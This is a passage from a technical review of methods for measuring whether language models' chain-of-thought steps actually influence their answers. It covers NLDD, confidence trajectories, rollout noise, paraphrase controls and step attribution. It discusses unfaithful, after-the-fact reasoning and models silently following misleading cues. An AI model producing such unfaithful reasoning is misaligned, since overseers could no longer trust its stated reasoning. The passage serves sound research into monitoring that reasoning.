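Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They prefer logit differences because each internal component adds its output to a running total from which the model computes its logits. A component can easily add 1 to a logit difference, whatever the other components have done, but it can't easily add 0.20 to a probability.

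The argument is weaker for reasoning steps. A step affects the answer through many components at once, and later components can respond to what earlier ones have done, so there is no particular reason to expect a sentence to add a fixed amount to the log-odds. Still, the log-odds and the margin can show changes in a nearly certain model that the probability cannot.

Margins can also mislead. An edit odd enough to confuse the model may make all answers more equally likely, which shrinks the margin even if the original step contributed nothing to the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the opposite problem in patching, where damage to the model can look like an improvement because it lowers the score of a wrong answer that had ranked first. They recommend checking the scores of the individual answers and calculating several measures, since this takes almost no extra compute once the model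 has run. Where the measures disagree, they trust the logit difference most.

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) reports both logits and probabilities for multiple-choice questions. Logits can show that a component has lowered an option's score even when that option's probability is already close to zero. Probabilities are easier to compare between models whose logits have different ranges, and they distinguish a change in one option from a general rise in all the logits.

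The choice should depend on what the measurement is for. Absolute change is the better measure of whether a step altered what users see, because a fall in the probability of a correct answer from 0.999 to 0.995 affects only four answers in a thousand. Someone worried about rare failures may care more that the failure rate has risen fivefold. Relative change also makes sense for rare but harmful answers, such as a blackmail threat, where halving a probability of 0.02 would be worthwhile. The same reduction may mean very little for an ordinary wrong answer in the middle of a trace.

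### Normalized Logit Difference Decay

Ye, Loffgren and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, combine the logit margin with a relative shift. They call their score Normalized Logit Difference Decay (NLDD) and present it as a way to compare models with different ranges of logits. It takes three calculations:

S = average, over unaltered traces, of the standard deviation of the final logits across the vocabulary

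LD = (highest logit of a correct answer token − highest logit of any other token) ÷ S

NLDD = (LD intact − LD altered) ÷ |LD intact| × 100

A score of 50% means the edit halved the margin. A score above 100% means a correct answer lost its lead, and a negative score means the margin grew.

The constant S has no effect on the score, although it is meant to make models comparable. Every term in the fraction is divided by S, so it cancels. Suppose the margin falls from 4.0 to 3.0. If S is 2, the standardised margins are 2.0 and 1.5, and the NLDD is 0.5 ÷ 2.0, or 25%. If S is 10, they are 0.4 and 0.3, and the NLDD is 0.1 ÷ 0.4, which is also 25%. S can affect only which traces the researchers exclude for having a margin too close to zero.

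In an appendix, Ye and colleagues give several reasons for using the constant. They note that Gemma-2, one of their models, limits extreme logits, and argue that this affects the margin and S in proportion. If the limit shrank all logits by the same factor, that factor would cancel in the ratio without S. If it compresses high logits more than low ones, as such limits normally do, S cannot correct for that. Ye and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that the proportion is "not guaranteed".

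They use one S for all traces because, they write, scaling each trace separately would inflate the significance of noise in traces where the model has low confidence. This worry is sensible, but the last formula also inflates that noise, because it divides each trace's change by that trace's own margin.

### Dividing by a small margin

Suppose an edit lowers the margin by 1.0 in each of two traces. In the first, the margin falls from 4.0 to 3.0, for an NLDD of 25%. In the second, it falls from 0.1 to −0.9, for an NLDD of 1000%. If there are only two possible answers, the probability of the correct one falls from 0.982 to 0.953 in the first trace and from 0.525 to 0.289 in the second. The drop in probability is about eight times as large in the second trace, but the NLDD is forty times as large.

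Ye and colleagues exclude traces whose standardised margin is below 0.000001 in size, but this threshold is far too low to help. They ran the models in bfloat16, a number format with only two or three significant digits, in which neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If the logits are stored in this format and lie in that range, the filter removes only exact ties. A margin of 0.125 passes the filter, and a drop of 1.0 from that margin counts as a relative change of 800%.

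A few such traces can dominate an average. If nine traces score 10% and one scores 900%, the mean is 99%, which makes it look as if the typical edit removed nearly all of the model's confidence. Averaging the margins before dividing mostly avoids this problem. The two traces above have a mean NLDD of 512.5%, but their average margin falls by only 48.8%, from 2.05 to 1.05.

*A Implies B* (2024), which uses patching to study logical reasoning, calibrates its logit differences with averages over samples in this way. Zhang and Nanda instead divide by the gap between the logit differences for the intact and the altered prompt, so their score is the share of the damage that a patch repairs. For reasoning steps, one could similarly divide a step's effect by the effect of altering the whole trace. That effect can also be small, but this would at least show that the trace as a whole has little influence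 on the answer. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) had already reported a similar relative measure, the average "fractional logit difference decrease", for its patches.

### What Ye and colleagues found

The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and Gemma-2-9B, all small models that are now well behind the best. They used 100 examples from each of three tasks:

- Dyck-n, where the model reads a string of brackets and names the next closing bracket
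- PrOntoQA, the logic puzzles mentioned earlier, which are about invented creatures
- GSM8K, a set of school word problems

Each trace had up to five altered versions, each with one step changed and all later steps removed. The change was to the recorded depth in bracket problems, to the entities or the claim in logic problems ("Every wumpus is a zumpus" became "No wumpus is a zumpus"), and to a result in arithmetic problems (15×2=30 became 15×2=32). An altered version could differ from the original by at most two tokens and could not be too improbable according to the model under test.

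The table gives each model's accuracy before and after the edits, next to its average NLDD.

| Model | Dyck-n accuracy | Dyck-n NLDD | PrOntoQA accuracy | PrOntoQA NLDD | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K NLDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 64% to 61% | 3.0% | 100% to 92% | 20.6% | 100% to 75% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek | 47% to 42% | 9.5% | 100% to 50% | 84.3% | 100% to 56% | 96.1% |
| Gemma | 0% to 0% | 12.5% | 99% to 78% | −52.5% | 100% to 70% | 61.5% |

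On the word problems, Llama and DeepSeek have almost the same NLDD, although the edits lowered DeepSeek's accuracy by 44 points and Llama's by only 25. Gemma's accuracy fell by 30 points, more than Llama's, but its NLDD is much lower. Accuracy and margins measure different things, so they needn't agree. But small starting margins could also produce this pattern, and we can't rule this out from the averages.

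The most striking result is Gemma's score of −52.5% on the logic puzzles, which it solved 99% of the time. The negative score means that, on average, the edits increased its margin for the correct answer. Ye and colleagues call this "anti-faithful" and take it as evidence that Gemma's reasoning justifies an answer the model already has. They also describe a complete causal disconnection from the trace. But by their own definition, a disconnected trace should score near zero, and a score of −52.5% means that editing the trace changed the model's confidence considerably.

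They write in one caption that Gemma's accuracy improves when the reasoning is corrupted, but their accuracy plot shows it falling from 99% to 78%. An answer that switches from right to wrong must have an NLDD above 100%. If both figures come from the same edited traces, about a fifth of the traces scored above 100%, so the rest must have averaged around −93% or lower to bring the mean down to −52.5%. Either the margin nearly doubled in most traces, or a few traces with tiny starting margins had very large negative scores.

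The edits may also explain part of the result. In the sample puzzle, the correct answer is "False", and changing "Every" to "No" could push a model towards "False" whether or not it follows the logic. In such puzzles, the model would become more confident in the right answer because it had read the altered step. Scoring puzzles with true and false answers separately would test this.

Gemma's result on the bracket task is odd for a different reason. The researchers say they report NLDD only for examples that the model gets right with an intact trace, but Gemma got none right. If they included wrong answers, the score would be hard to interpret, because the formula uses the absolute value of the starting margin. For example, a margin that falls from −2 to −3 scores +50%, even though the model was already wrong before the edit.

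### The claimed reasoning horizon

Ye and colleagues also calculated the average NLDD for edits at each position in the trace. They define the reasoning horizon as the position with the highest average, excluding the first step. They report that it falls 70% to 85% of the way through a trace and that later steps have little or negative effect on the answer. They suggest that developers could, in principle, remove those later steps.

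Only three of their nine combinations of model and task have a horizon between 70% and 85%. On PrOntoQA, the horizon for Llama and DeepSeek is the last of 16 steps, and on Dyck-n it is step 11 of 12 for both models. The plots also mark different horizons from the table. For Llama on PrOntoQA, the plot marks the first step, which the definition excludes.

Inferring decay from a maximum has a more basic problem. In any list of numbers, the values after the last occurrence of the maximum are lower by definition, so the steps after a peak could still matter a great deal. To support pruning, the researchers would need to cut unaltered traces at the horizon and show that the answers stay the same.

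Truncation makes the scores even harder to interpret. Ye and colleagues do not specify whether they also cut the intact trace after the step in question. Suppose they kept it whole, with a margin of 4.0, and that cutting it after the correct first step lowers the margin to 1.0. If altering that step lowers the margin further to 0.5, the NLDD is 87.5%, of which 75 points come from the missing steps and 12.5 from the edit. Cutting the trace after a later step removes fewer steps, so the part of the score that comes from truncation changes with the step's position.

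Cutting both traces at the same point would remove this problem, but the score would still conflate two effects, as the authors note. A low score for a late step could mean that the model made little use of it or that the earlier steps were already enough. In the longer pens trace, altering the final check would have little effect because the correct answer is already in the second line. A decline in NLDD after that line would mark where the answer first appeared in the trace, and the model might still be reading the later steps.

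In arithmetic, the peak may come late simply because late errors are easier for the model to copy. An edit close to the end changes a number that the model can copy directly into its answer. After an earlier edit, the model still has to do the remaining calculations without writing them down, and it may make other mistakes or go back to the question.

### What the step is compared with

"Relative" can also refer to the text that the step is compared with. Suppose a model that is forced to answer gives 30 with probability 0.20 before a step, 0.80 after it, and 0.78 after an altered version of it. The step adds 0.02 to the probability compared with the altered version, and 0.60 compared with no step.

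This could happen if the step were "3×12=36, and without the 6 broken pens that leaves 30", and the edit changed only 36 to 38. The model could still copy the 30. The difference of 0.02 accurately measures how much the answer depended on the number 36, but it doesn't show that the whole step was decorative.

The two comparisons can also differ in the other direction. If the probability is 0.80 both before and after a step, but 0.10 after an altered version, the edit has an effect of 0.70 even though adding the original step did not change the probability. This shows that misleading text at that position can affect the answer, but the original step may only have repeated what came before.

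Later in their study, Zhao and colleagues compare the model's confidence before and after a step and describe this as equivalent to their necessity test, which uses an altered step. The two are equivalent only if altering a step leaves the same confidence as leaving it out, which is not true in the examples above. The two approaches also identified different steps. When the researchers used each one to select high- and low-scoring steps for an experiment on the models' internal values, the results were clearly different, although this may be partly because the True-Thinking Score also includes sufficiency.

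Neither leaving the step out nor altering it is the better comparison in general. Leaving it out measures what the step's presence adds, including any benefit from its form or the extra tokens, while altering it tests whether one detail matters. A study that reports only the comparison with an altered step should describe its result as the effect of that detail.

### Following confidence through the trace

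The truncation tests described earlier need no altered steps. Plotting the probability of the final answer after every step gives a confidence trajectory. *STEP* (2026), for example, uses the cue "Final Answer:" and reads the probabilities of the options directly from the next token. It leaves out the closing line of the trace, which states the answer, so that a jump in probability there can't be mistaken for an effect of reasoning.

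*Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared these confidence trajectories for three types of model: instruction-tuned models, trained to follow requests; reasoning models, also trained by reinforcement learning to produce long reasoning traces; and distilled models, trained on the traces of a stronger reasoning model. The multiple-choice questions covered common sense, law-school admission puzzles, short mysteries and graduate-level science.

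Distilled models changed their initial answer in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for instruction-tuned models and 24% for reasoning models. Distilled models' confidence in their final answer also rose clearly, often with a sharp increase at the end. Instruction-tuned models' confidence stayed mostly flat, except on hard science questions. Among the reasoning models, Qwen3-32B's confidence was usually flat, while QwQ-32B's changed more, even when its answer stayed the same.

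Lewis-Lim and colleagues take the sharp rise at the end as a sign that the whole trace was necessary, but it could equally occur because the last step states the answer. They say that flat trajectories suggest reasoning after the fact but do not prove it. The choice of scale is another reason for caution. A rise from 0.97 to 0.999 looks flat on a plot of probabilities, but it increases the log-odds by 3.4, more than a rise from 0.20 to 0.80 does. The distilled models also started much less certain, so they had more room to rise.

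Averages can also hide the shape of individual trajectories. If confidence jumps from 0.30 to 0.90 at a single step in every trace, but at a different step in each, the average rises smoothly even though no individual trace does.

The researchers also compared confidence trajectories with whether the traces mentioned using a misleading cue in the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the options. They looked at cases where the model switched to the suggested option. In some distilled models, confidence in that option rose over the course of traces that never mentioned using the cue. In reasoning models, confidence often started high and stayed flat, even when the trace explicitly acknowledged the cue. A flat trajectory is therefore poor evidence that a trace is unfaithful, and a rising one is poor evidence that it is faithful.

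Rising confidence isn't evidence of a correct answer. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images as well as text, on visual mathematics problems. At each point in the trace, the researchers took the probability of the final answer and subtracted its probability with no reasoning. The average rise was about the same whether the final answer was right or wrong.

*Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) reports a seemingly opposite result, with confidence rising more in correct traces and sometimes falling towards the end of wrong ones. But the paper measures the model's confidence in the tokens it is writing, averaged over ten sections of each trace, rather than its confidence in the final answer. The two results don't conflict, because a model can be confident in every token of an argument even when the argument only slightly raises its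 confidence in an answer.

Trajectories compare confidence before and after a step, so the step in the earlier example would get the full 0.60. They can't show which part of the step was responsible. A researcher who has already forced an answer before and after each step can make both comparisons by forcing just one more answer after an altered version of the step.

### Answers with more than one token

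Many answers consist of several tokens, and the scale then has to apply to the whole answer. For the word problems, Ye and colleagues used the first token's margin as a stand-in, which can miss the effect entirely in models that write numbers digit by digit. Their sample edit changes 15×2=30 to 15×2=32, and both results start with "3". Suppose that with the intact trace, a model gives "3" a probability of 0.99 and then "0" a probability of 0.95, so that 30 has a probability of about 0.94. If the edit leaves "3" at 0.99 but lowers "0" to 0.10, the answer's probability falls to about 0.10, while the first token's margin doesn't change.

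Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer, but it makes longer answers more sensitive to small changes in each token. If each token in a ten-token answer falls from 0.95 to 0.90, the probability of the whole answer falls from 0.60 to 0.35. Averaging the token probabilities instead gives a fall of 0.05. Either figure can be useful as long as the reader knows which one it is.

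The best wrong answer is also harder to find when answers have several tokens, because there are too many possibilities to score. An edit with one definite consequence makes this easier, because the researcher can compare the original answer with the one that follows from the edit. If the probability of "2" after "3" rises from 0.03 to 0.85 in the example above, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of 30 and 32 falls from about 3.5 to −2.1. This shows that the model became less sure of 30 and moved to 32.

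For multiple-choice questions, confidence can also be calculated over the listed options only, so that their probabilities add up to 1, as Lewis-Lim and colleagues do. Suppose there are two options, and the model gives A a probability of 0.02 and B a probability of 0.01 because most of the probability is on continuing the reasoning. If an edit halves both, A's relative shift is 50% over the full vocabulary but zero over the two options, where A stays at 0.67. The edit has made the model less likely to answer at that point, but has not changed the relative probabilities of the two options.

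### What to report

A reader can calculate the absolute shift, relative shift, log ratio and log-odds shift from two probabilities, but can't recover the probabilities from any one of these shifts. A study should therefore report the confidence just before the step, after the original step, and after the altered step. For the step discussed above, these are 0.20, 0.80 and 0.78. Very high confidence should be reported to more than two decimal places, because 0.999 and 0.995 both round to 1.00.

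The report should name the scale used for any ranking. It should also state whether the probability is for the whole answer or only its first token, and whether it is computed over the full vocabulary or only the listed options. For logit margins, it should give both the starting and final values. If confidence is estimated by counting rollouts, the report should include the counts, because log-odds are infinite when all the rollouts agree. If it averages ratios, it should also show the distribution of starting values, since one trace that starts close to zero can outweigh all the others.

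## How large must an effect be before it means anything?

A step can seem to influence the answer even when its content makes no difference. Answer counts vary slightly from one set of rollouts to the next. Editing a step also changes its wording, and the model may be responding to that. Sampling more rollouts makes the counts steadier but doesn't remove the effect of the wording, so a study needs separate checks for random variation and for wording.

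### Sampling noise

Suppose a model would answer 30 in half of all the rollouts it could produce from some point in a trace. A researcher who samples 100 of them will rarely count exactly 50. The standard error measures how far off the estimate typically is:

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n) = √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100) = 0.05

Here p is the true rate and n is the number of rollouts. Scoring a step means subtracting one such estimate from another, and their standard errors combine to √(0.05² + 0.05²), or about 0.07. A step with no effect will therefore show a difference of at least 0.14 in either direction about one time in twenty. The errors are smaller when the model is nearly certain. With a true rate of 0.95, the standard error of the difference is 0.03.

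Real effects of this size are also easy to miss. Du and colleagues sampled 50 rollouts at each step. They calculate that, when the model's answers are evenly split, comparing two neighbouring positions would detect a change of 0.28 about 80% of the time. Detecting a change of 0.10 as reliably would take about 392 rollouts at each position. By the same formula, 100 rollouts are enough for a change of 0.20.

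Bogdan and colleagues' filter for meaning adds noise because it discards rollouts. If 50 of the 100 replacements pass the filter, the standard error of the difference rises to 0.09, and if only ten pass, it rises to 0.17. Reading the probability of a forced answer directly from the model avoids sampling noise but measures only the step's direct effect.

### Why KL divergence comes out too high

Errors in a simple difference tend to cancel when we average over many steps, because chance raises some differences and lowers others. This doesn't happen with a KL divergence, which is never negative. Suppose the model's true rate of answering 30 is 0.5 with or without a sentence, but the researcher counts that answer in 47 of 100 samples with the sentence and 54 of 100 without it. The divergence is 0.54 × log(0.54/0.47) + 0.46 × log(0.46/0.53), or about 0.01. It would also be about 0.01 if the counts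 were swapped.

When nothing has changed and no answer is rare, the average KL divergence between two samples is roughly

(number of possible answers − 1) ÷ 2 × (1/n + 1/m)

where n and m are the numbers of rollouts in the two groups. For two answers and 100 rollouts in each group this is 0.01, and for five answers it is 0.04. A category of sentences can therefore have a positive average score even if none of its sentences has any effect.

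The bias also grows as the filter discards more rollouts. With two possible answers, it is 0.015 if 50 replacements pass the filter and 0.055 if only ten do. Resampled calculations are the most likely to repeat the original and fail the filter, so the bias should inflate their scores more than those of plans. Bogdan and colleagues still found that plans scored higher, which makes their result a little more convincing. However, the bias could favour plans if they tend to appear while many different answers remain possible.

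Rare answers cause a worse problem. If the answer 32 appears twice in 100 rollouts without the sentence and never with it, the formula divides by zero and the divergence is infinite. *Estimation of KL Divergence* (2016) shows that the direct estimate has an infinite bias for this reason, and analyses the usual remedy of adding a small constant to the counts for the second distribution, here the rollouts with the sentence. The result depends heavily on the constant: adding 1 to each of these counts gives a divergence of 0.004, while adding 0.01 gives 0.086, about twenty times as much.

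With a permutation test, the researcher doesn't have to calculate the bias. The researcher pools the rollouts from both groups, splits them at random into two new groups of the original sizes, and recomputes the divergence. Repeating this thousands of times shows what divergences chance alone would produce. The original divergence counts as evidence of an effect only if few of the shuffled ones are at least as large.

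### Testing every sentence of a trace

Bogdan and colleagues' traces average 144 sentences. If no sentence in such a trace had any effect, a test with a 5% false positive rate would flag about seven. The largest of the 144 chance differences would typically be around 0.2, so the sentence that seems most important could easily rank first by chance. Neighbouring sentences also share rollouts, because the group that keeps one sentence is the group that leaves out the next. An unusual batch can therefore produce false effects for two consecutive sentences, in opposite directions.

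The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. For 144 sentences and 100 rollouts in each group, a difference must then exceed about 0.25 to be significant, and many real effects are smaller. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict because it limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. In Du and colleagues' simulations, it still detected a change of 0.2 less than 5% of the time.

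Du and colleagues instead pool the rollouts from whole stretches of a trace. If the probability of the answer is 0.40 at each of 25 steps and 0.60 at each of the next 25, each stretch has 1,250 rollouts, and the standard error of the difference falls to 0.02. An algorithm finds the boundaries between stretches. It applies a penalty for each boundary, set so that it finds a boundary in at most 2% of simulated traces with no change. The step at a boundary counts as consequential if the change passes their threshold of 0.1 and it is clear from the data that the change happens at that step. They kept 7,563 of 17,310 boundaries. The median change was about 0.31, so the method mostly finds effects well above its threshold.

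To check the results, they split the 50 rollouts at each position in half, selected steps using one half and measured them again using the other. Of the consequential steps, 97% to 99% passed again. When they compared neighbouring positions one pair at a time, only 10% to 36% of the flagged steps passed again, and the effects shrank to 15% to 59% of the first estimate. Most of those steps had evidently passed the first time by chance.

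The method assumes that the probability stays level between sudden jumps. When the researchers simulated a gradual rise over five steps, the method attributed the whole change to a single step 81% of the time. Signs of gradual rises appeared in up to 13% of real traces, depending on the model and the measure, and were most common with reasoning mode on.

### Sensitivity to any edit

A large effect that replicates perfectly may still have nothing to do with a step's content. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about experiments that change one detail of a prompt and check whether the answer changes. Those experiments do not edit reasoning steps, so applying the argument to a trace takes some further work.

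One experiment used 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender should not matter. When the gender was swapped, a model with 8 billion parameters changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When the gender was left alone and part of the question was reworded, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time. The difference could easily be due to chance, so the 14.9% figure doesn't by itself show gender bias. A model with 70 billion parameters changed its answer 7.4% of the time after a gender swap and 6.0% after a paraphrase, a small but statistically significant difference.

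Researchers can't change a patient's gender in a text without also changing its wording. This makes the edit a compound treatment, the causal inference term for one that combines the change of interest with other changes. The same change can also be written in many ways, and the model may react differently to each. Yang and colleagues therefore compare the edit with a paraphrase, much as a drug trial compares a drug with a placebo.

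The paraphrase has to change about as much text as the edit does. On two of three questions about patients' treatment, paraphrases that altered 5% of the tokens changed 5% or 6% of the answers, while those that altered 60% changed 13% or 14%. A paraphrase that changes much more text than the edit would therefore hide the edit's effect, and one that changes much less would exaggerate it. The researchers had another model rewrite each prompt up to 50 times, aiming for a share of changed tokens within half a percentage point of the edit's.

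They then repeated an earlier study of medical advice, using 100 patient descriptions, three yes-or-no questions, four kinds of edit and two Llama models. The edits swapped the patient's gender, removed it, or made the language more uncertain or more colourful. With five measures of change, this made 120 tests. Five were significant, all for colourful language in the smaller model. None of the gender edits had a detectable effect beyond that of a paraphrase.

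The authors acknowledge that tests on only 100 descriptions could have missed modest effects. They also note that a paraphrase may change the meaning slightly, which would make the control too strict. The matching failed for many of the longer edits, and the paraphrase changed less text than the edit did. That makes the control too lenient, so the result for colourful language is less secure than those for gender.

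Yang and colleagues also tested the edits against sampling noise alone, by drawing ten answers for each version of a prompt and running a permutation test. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 had effects larger than the noise, but only 2 of these were also significant when compared with a paraphrase. The two tests use different statistics and the paraphrase comparison is stricter, so we don't know how much of the drop from 14 to 2 is due to wording. Still, an effect larger than sampling noise is not enough to show that the content mattered.

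### Size and direction

Yang and colleagues tested whether each edit changed the output more than a paraphrase did. For every prompt, they computed the KL divergence between the answers to the original and edited versions, and subtracted the divergence for the paraphrase. They then used a paired t-test to check whether the average difference was reliably above zero. They did the same with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions lie from their average and never exceeds 1. For the share of changed answers and two related measures, which each give one number for the whole set of prompts, they resampled the prompts 1,000 times to see how often the gap disappeared.

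In their simulations, the two divergences detected moderate effects reliably, while the share of changed answers detected only slightly more of them than chance would produce. The divergences do better only because they use exact probabilities from the model. A KL divergence estimated from rollouts uses the same noisy counts as a simple difference and also has the upward bias described above, so this finding is no reason to prefer it for resampled steps.

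A divergence measures how much a model's answer probabilities change, but not which answer they shift toward. That direction mattered in an experiment where researchers gave two Qwen3 models 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses and asked for each person's profession. Changing a man's biography to a woman's lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, and the opposite change raised them. For a model undecided between the two professions, this would lower the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38%. The models were usually far more certain, so in the larger one the gender swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did.

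We have no reason to expect a paraphrase to shift answers consistently towards one profession, so a consistent shift is strong evidence that gender itself matters. Suppose rewording typically moves the log-odds by 1.0, up or down at random, and the edit's content always lowers them by a further 0.5. The typical size of the change is √(1.0² + 0.5²), or 1.12, which is hard to distinguish from the 1.0 that rewording alone produces. The average change is −0.5 instead of zero, which is much easier to detect.

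This is a reason to be cautious about another of their results. They tested 70 invented decisions, such as whether to approve a request, and compared 14 profiles with that of a white 60-year-old man. Describing the person as Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average in the 70-billion-parameter model, but no profile's effect differed significantly from that of a paraphrase. The tests compared only the size of the changes. Comparing their average direction as well would have tested more fairly whether the model treats the profiles differently.

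### Applying the control to reasoning steps

For a reasoning step, the control is a paraphrase at the same position that changes about as many tokens as the edit. The researcher also has to treat the later steps in the same way and use as many rollouts. Here are invented probabilities for the first line of the pens trace:

| Version of the line | Probability of the answer 30 |
|---|---|
| Original: "The boxes hold 3×12=36 pens" | 0.95 |
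| Paraphrase: "The boxes contain 3×12=36 pens" | 0.90 |
| Edit: "The boxes hold 3×12=38 pens" | 0.60 |

The edit lowers the probability by 0.35 and the paraphrase lowers it by 0.05, so the change in content accounts for 0.30. This equals the difference between the paraphrase and the edit, because the original's probability cancels out. With 100 rollouts for each version, the standard error of this difference is about 0.06. Researchers should use several paraphrases if possible, because one unlucky wording could make the control too strict.

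Rewording a trace can do more harm than this. *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?* (2026) tests how a model performs when it continues from a shortened version of its earlier reasoning. As a control, the researchers paraphrased the reasoning at nearly its original length, and the model solved 59 of 69 tasks, down from 68. The paraphrases may have lost details that the model needed, but without this control, researchers could have attributed the same loss to whatever edit they were testing.

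A control should change about as much of the text as the edit it is compared with. The paraphrases in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) keep roughly the original word count, but a sentence can keep its length while every word changes. In the pens line, the edit alters one number, so the control should alter only one word.

Someone also has to check that a paraphrase keeps the meaning. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) includes an audit of 400 generated paraphrases, 13 of which changed the numbers. One turned "five pen pals and stopped writing to two" into "the remaining 3", which does the subtraction for the model. For 69% of the questions, the generator produced the same rewording twice, so asking for several paraphrases doesn't guarantee that they will differ.

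When the edit is a deletion, the natural control is to delete something else of the same length. *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (2026) masks the correct answer in a passage that a model consults to answer a question, masks the same number of other words as a control, and takes the difference between the two effects. An edit's content can still have an effect after such a control. In *What Would Fix This RAG Failure?* (2026), adding evidence that supports the right answer had an effect of 0.22 compared with sham edits of matching length and position. In a reasoning trace, the researcher would have to choose the control deletion carefully, because it might remove a step that matters.

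Zhao and colleagues argue that their edits need little correction for wording, since adding at most 3 to a number leaves a step's length, wording and logic nearly unchanged. This is reasonable for steps with numbers, but it doesn't cover steps in words, which they delete. Correcting for wording also matters more for high scores than for low ones. If altering a step barely changes the model's confidence, there is little effect for wording to explain, so a paraphrase control would mainly test the few steps that seem important.

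Resampling already provides a control, because the sentences that the meaning filter discards are the model's own paraphrases of the original sentence. After removing any paraphrases that change a number, the researcher could compare the answers that follow the rest with those that follow the original, which would show how much the wording matters.

A planted mistake also differs from a paraphrase in that it is false. Any error may lead a model to recheck its work, even if the answer doesn't depend on the detail that was changed. A second control could be an error of the same size in a detail that doesn't affect the answer, such as the price of the pens.

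The direction of the change also helps identify its cause. If the answers move from 30 to 32 after the edit, general sensitivity is an unlikely explanation. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, use a looser version of this check. They edited one step, cut the trace there and had the model continue. For Gemma-2-9B, the edits led to wrong answers 4% of the time on school word problems and 41% of the time on a set of hard reasoning tasks. None of their seven kinds of edit preserves the meaning, so part of the 41% may be due to general sensitivity. But words that appeared only in the edit recurred more often in continuations that ended in wrong answers than in those that ignored the edit, which suggests that the content had an effect.

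Jia and Mu tested only traces that had ended in the right answer, as many studies do, and this choice can also change the size of an effect. Suppose 60 of 100 traces are correct, and an edit changes the answer as it should in 45 of these and in 20 of the other 40. The rate is 65% over all traces but 75% over the correct ones. In *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, Pan and Pan (2026) measured this gap on arithmetic tasks where a program works out the right answer after each edit. The rate was higher over correct traces for all four models they tested, by 7.4 percentage points for GLM-5.3, their main model. They recommend using all traces whenever researchers can determine the right answer after the edit.

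### Importance as expected reward

Du and colleagues measure the importance of a step by its advantage, the change in an answer's probability described earlier. This equals the change in expected reward, because they assign a reward of 1 to a rollout that ends in that answer and 0 to any other. In the geometry solution from their study, the doubt about the coordinates of one point had an advantage of about 0.42. With 50 rollouts before the step and 50 after it, the standard error is about 0.08, so the advantage is more than five times the standard error.

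The rollouts from before a step include some in which the model writes the same step again. Du and colleagues prove that comparing a step only with different steps gives

advantage ÷ (1 − probability of writing the same step again)

For the line "3×12=36" in the earlier filter example, this is 0.15 ÷ 0.30, or 0.50, as before. The division also magnifies errors, so an error of 0.05 in the advantage becomes 0.17. This version was not tested, because it is hard to decide when two steps count as the same.

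They also used the advantage to study hints. They gave a small Qwen3 model 100 posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly, choosing posts where most readers thought the author had. Without a hint, 58% of the model's responses contained a consequential step. When they added a line saying that an expert thought the author was not in the wrong, only 15% did, and the model agreed with the expert 95% of the time. The hint had often made the answer nearly certain before the reasoning began, so the steps could do little to change it.

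### Can a reader tell which steps matter?

Having another model read the trace and pick out the important steps would take much less compute than sampling 50 rollouts at every step. Du and colleagues tested this with four Qwen models of up to 32 billion parameters as judges. They gave each judge the question, the correct answer, the full response and one step, and asked it to rate the step's advantage between −1 and 1.

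Each judge's score measures how well its ratings rank consequential steps above the others. It is roughly the share of flagged steps that are consequential, averaged over shorter and longer lists of flagged steps. Only about 2% of steps were consequential, so random guessing scores about 0.02.

Even a perfect judge would score below 1, because the labels come from a limited number of rollouts and some are wrong. The researchers estimated the best realistic score, called the noise ceiling, by using half the rollouts to predict the labels computed from the other half. This gave about 0.6. A judge that knew the true advantages could probably score a little higher, since the predictions in this test are noisy too.

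The best judge scored 0.065 on problems from the main datasets and 0.080 on a separate set, about one-ninth and one-sixth of the respective ceilings. Larger judges did better, so current frontier models, which are far stronger, might close some of the gap. Judges of every size did no better than guessing when they were asked to estimate the probability of the answer before and after a step and the two estimates were subtracted.

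The researchers then trained models on the measured probabilities to act as critics. On responses that ended in a wrong answer, the critics scored 0.28 to 0.30, about half the ceiling. The 0.5% of steps they ranked highest were consequential about as often as the ceiling allowed. On responses that ended in the right answer, the critics scored only 0.065 to 0.10, and the largest critic did no better than the smallest.

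Du and colleagues suggest that the consequential step may be easier to identify in wrong answers partly because it is often the one that states the answer. For correct answers, they conclude that the text may contain little information about which steps mattered. This seems plausible, because a step's advantage depends on what else the model might have written, which the text doesn't show. For example, the line "3×12=36" has an advantage near zero in a model that always gets this product right, but the same line could have a large advantage in a model that often gets it wrong.

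## How can the influence of one step on another be traced?

Every score described so far, including the advantage, measures a step's effect on the final answer. In the pens trace, the first line had a direct effect of only 0.02 and a total effect of 0.68, but neither number shows which later lines carried the influence. Some influence never reaches the answer, for example when the model corrects a planted mistake. Wei and colleagues object to answer-only scores because these scores leave out a step's effects on other steps.

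Someone who wants to find where an error began, or why a model wrote a suspicious sentence halfway through its reasoning, needs a score for how much each step influenced each later one.

### Removing one unit at a time

Wei and colleagues' method, AttriCoT, works on one finished trace and never has the model write anything new:

1. Split the question and the model's output into units, such as sentences or paragraphs.
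2. Delete one unit and leave the rest of the text as it is.
3. Run the model once over the remaining text and record the probability it gives to each token already there.
4. For each unit after the gap, average the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities.
5. Do the same for every other unit, and once for the complete text.
6. Fit a linear model for each output unit.

The linear model is

mean log probability of a unit = constant + sum of the coefficients of the earlier units that are present

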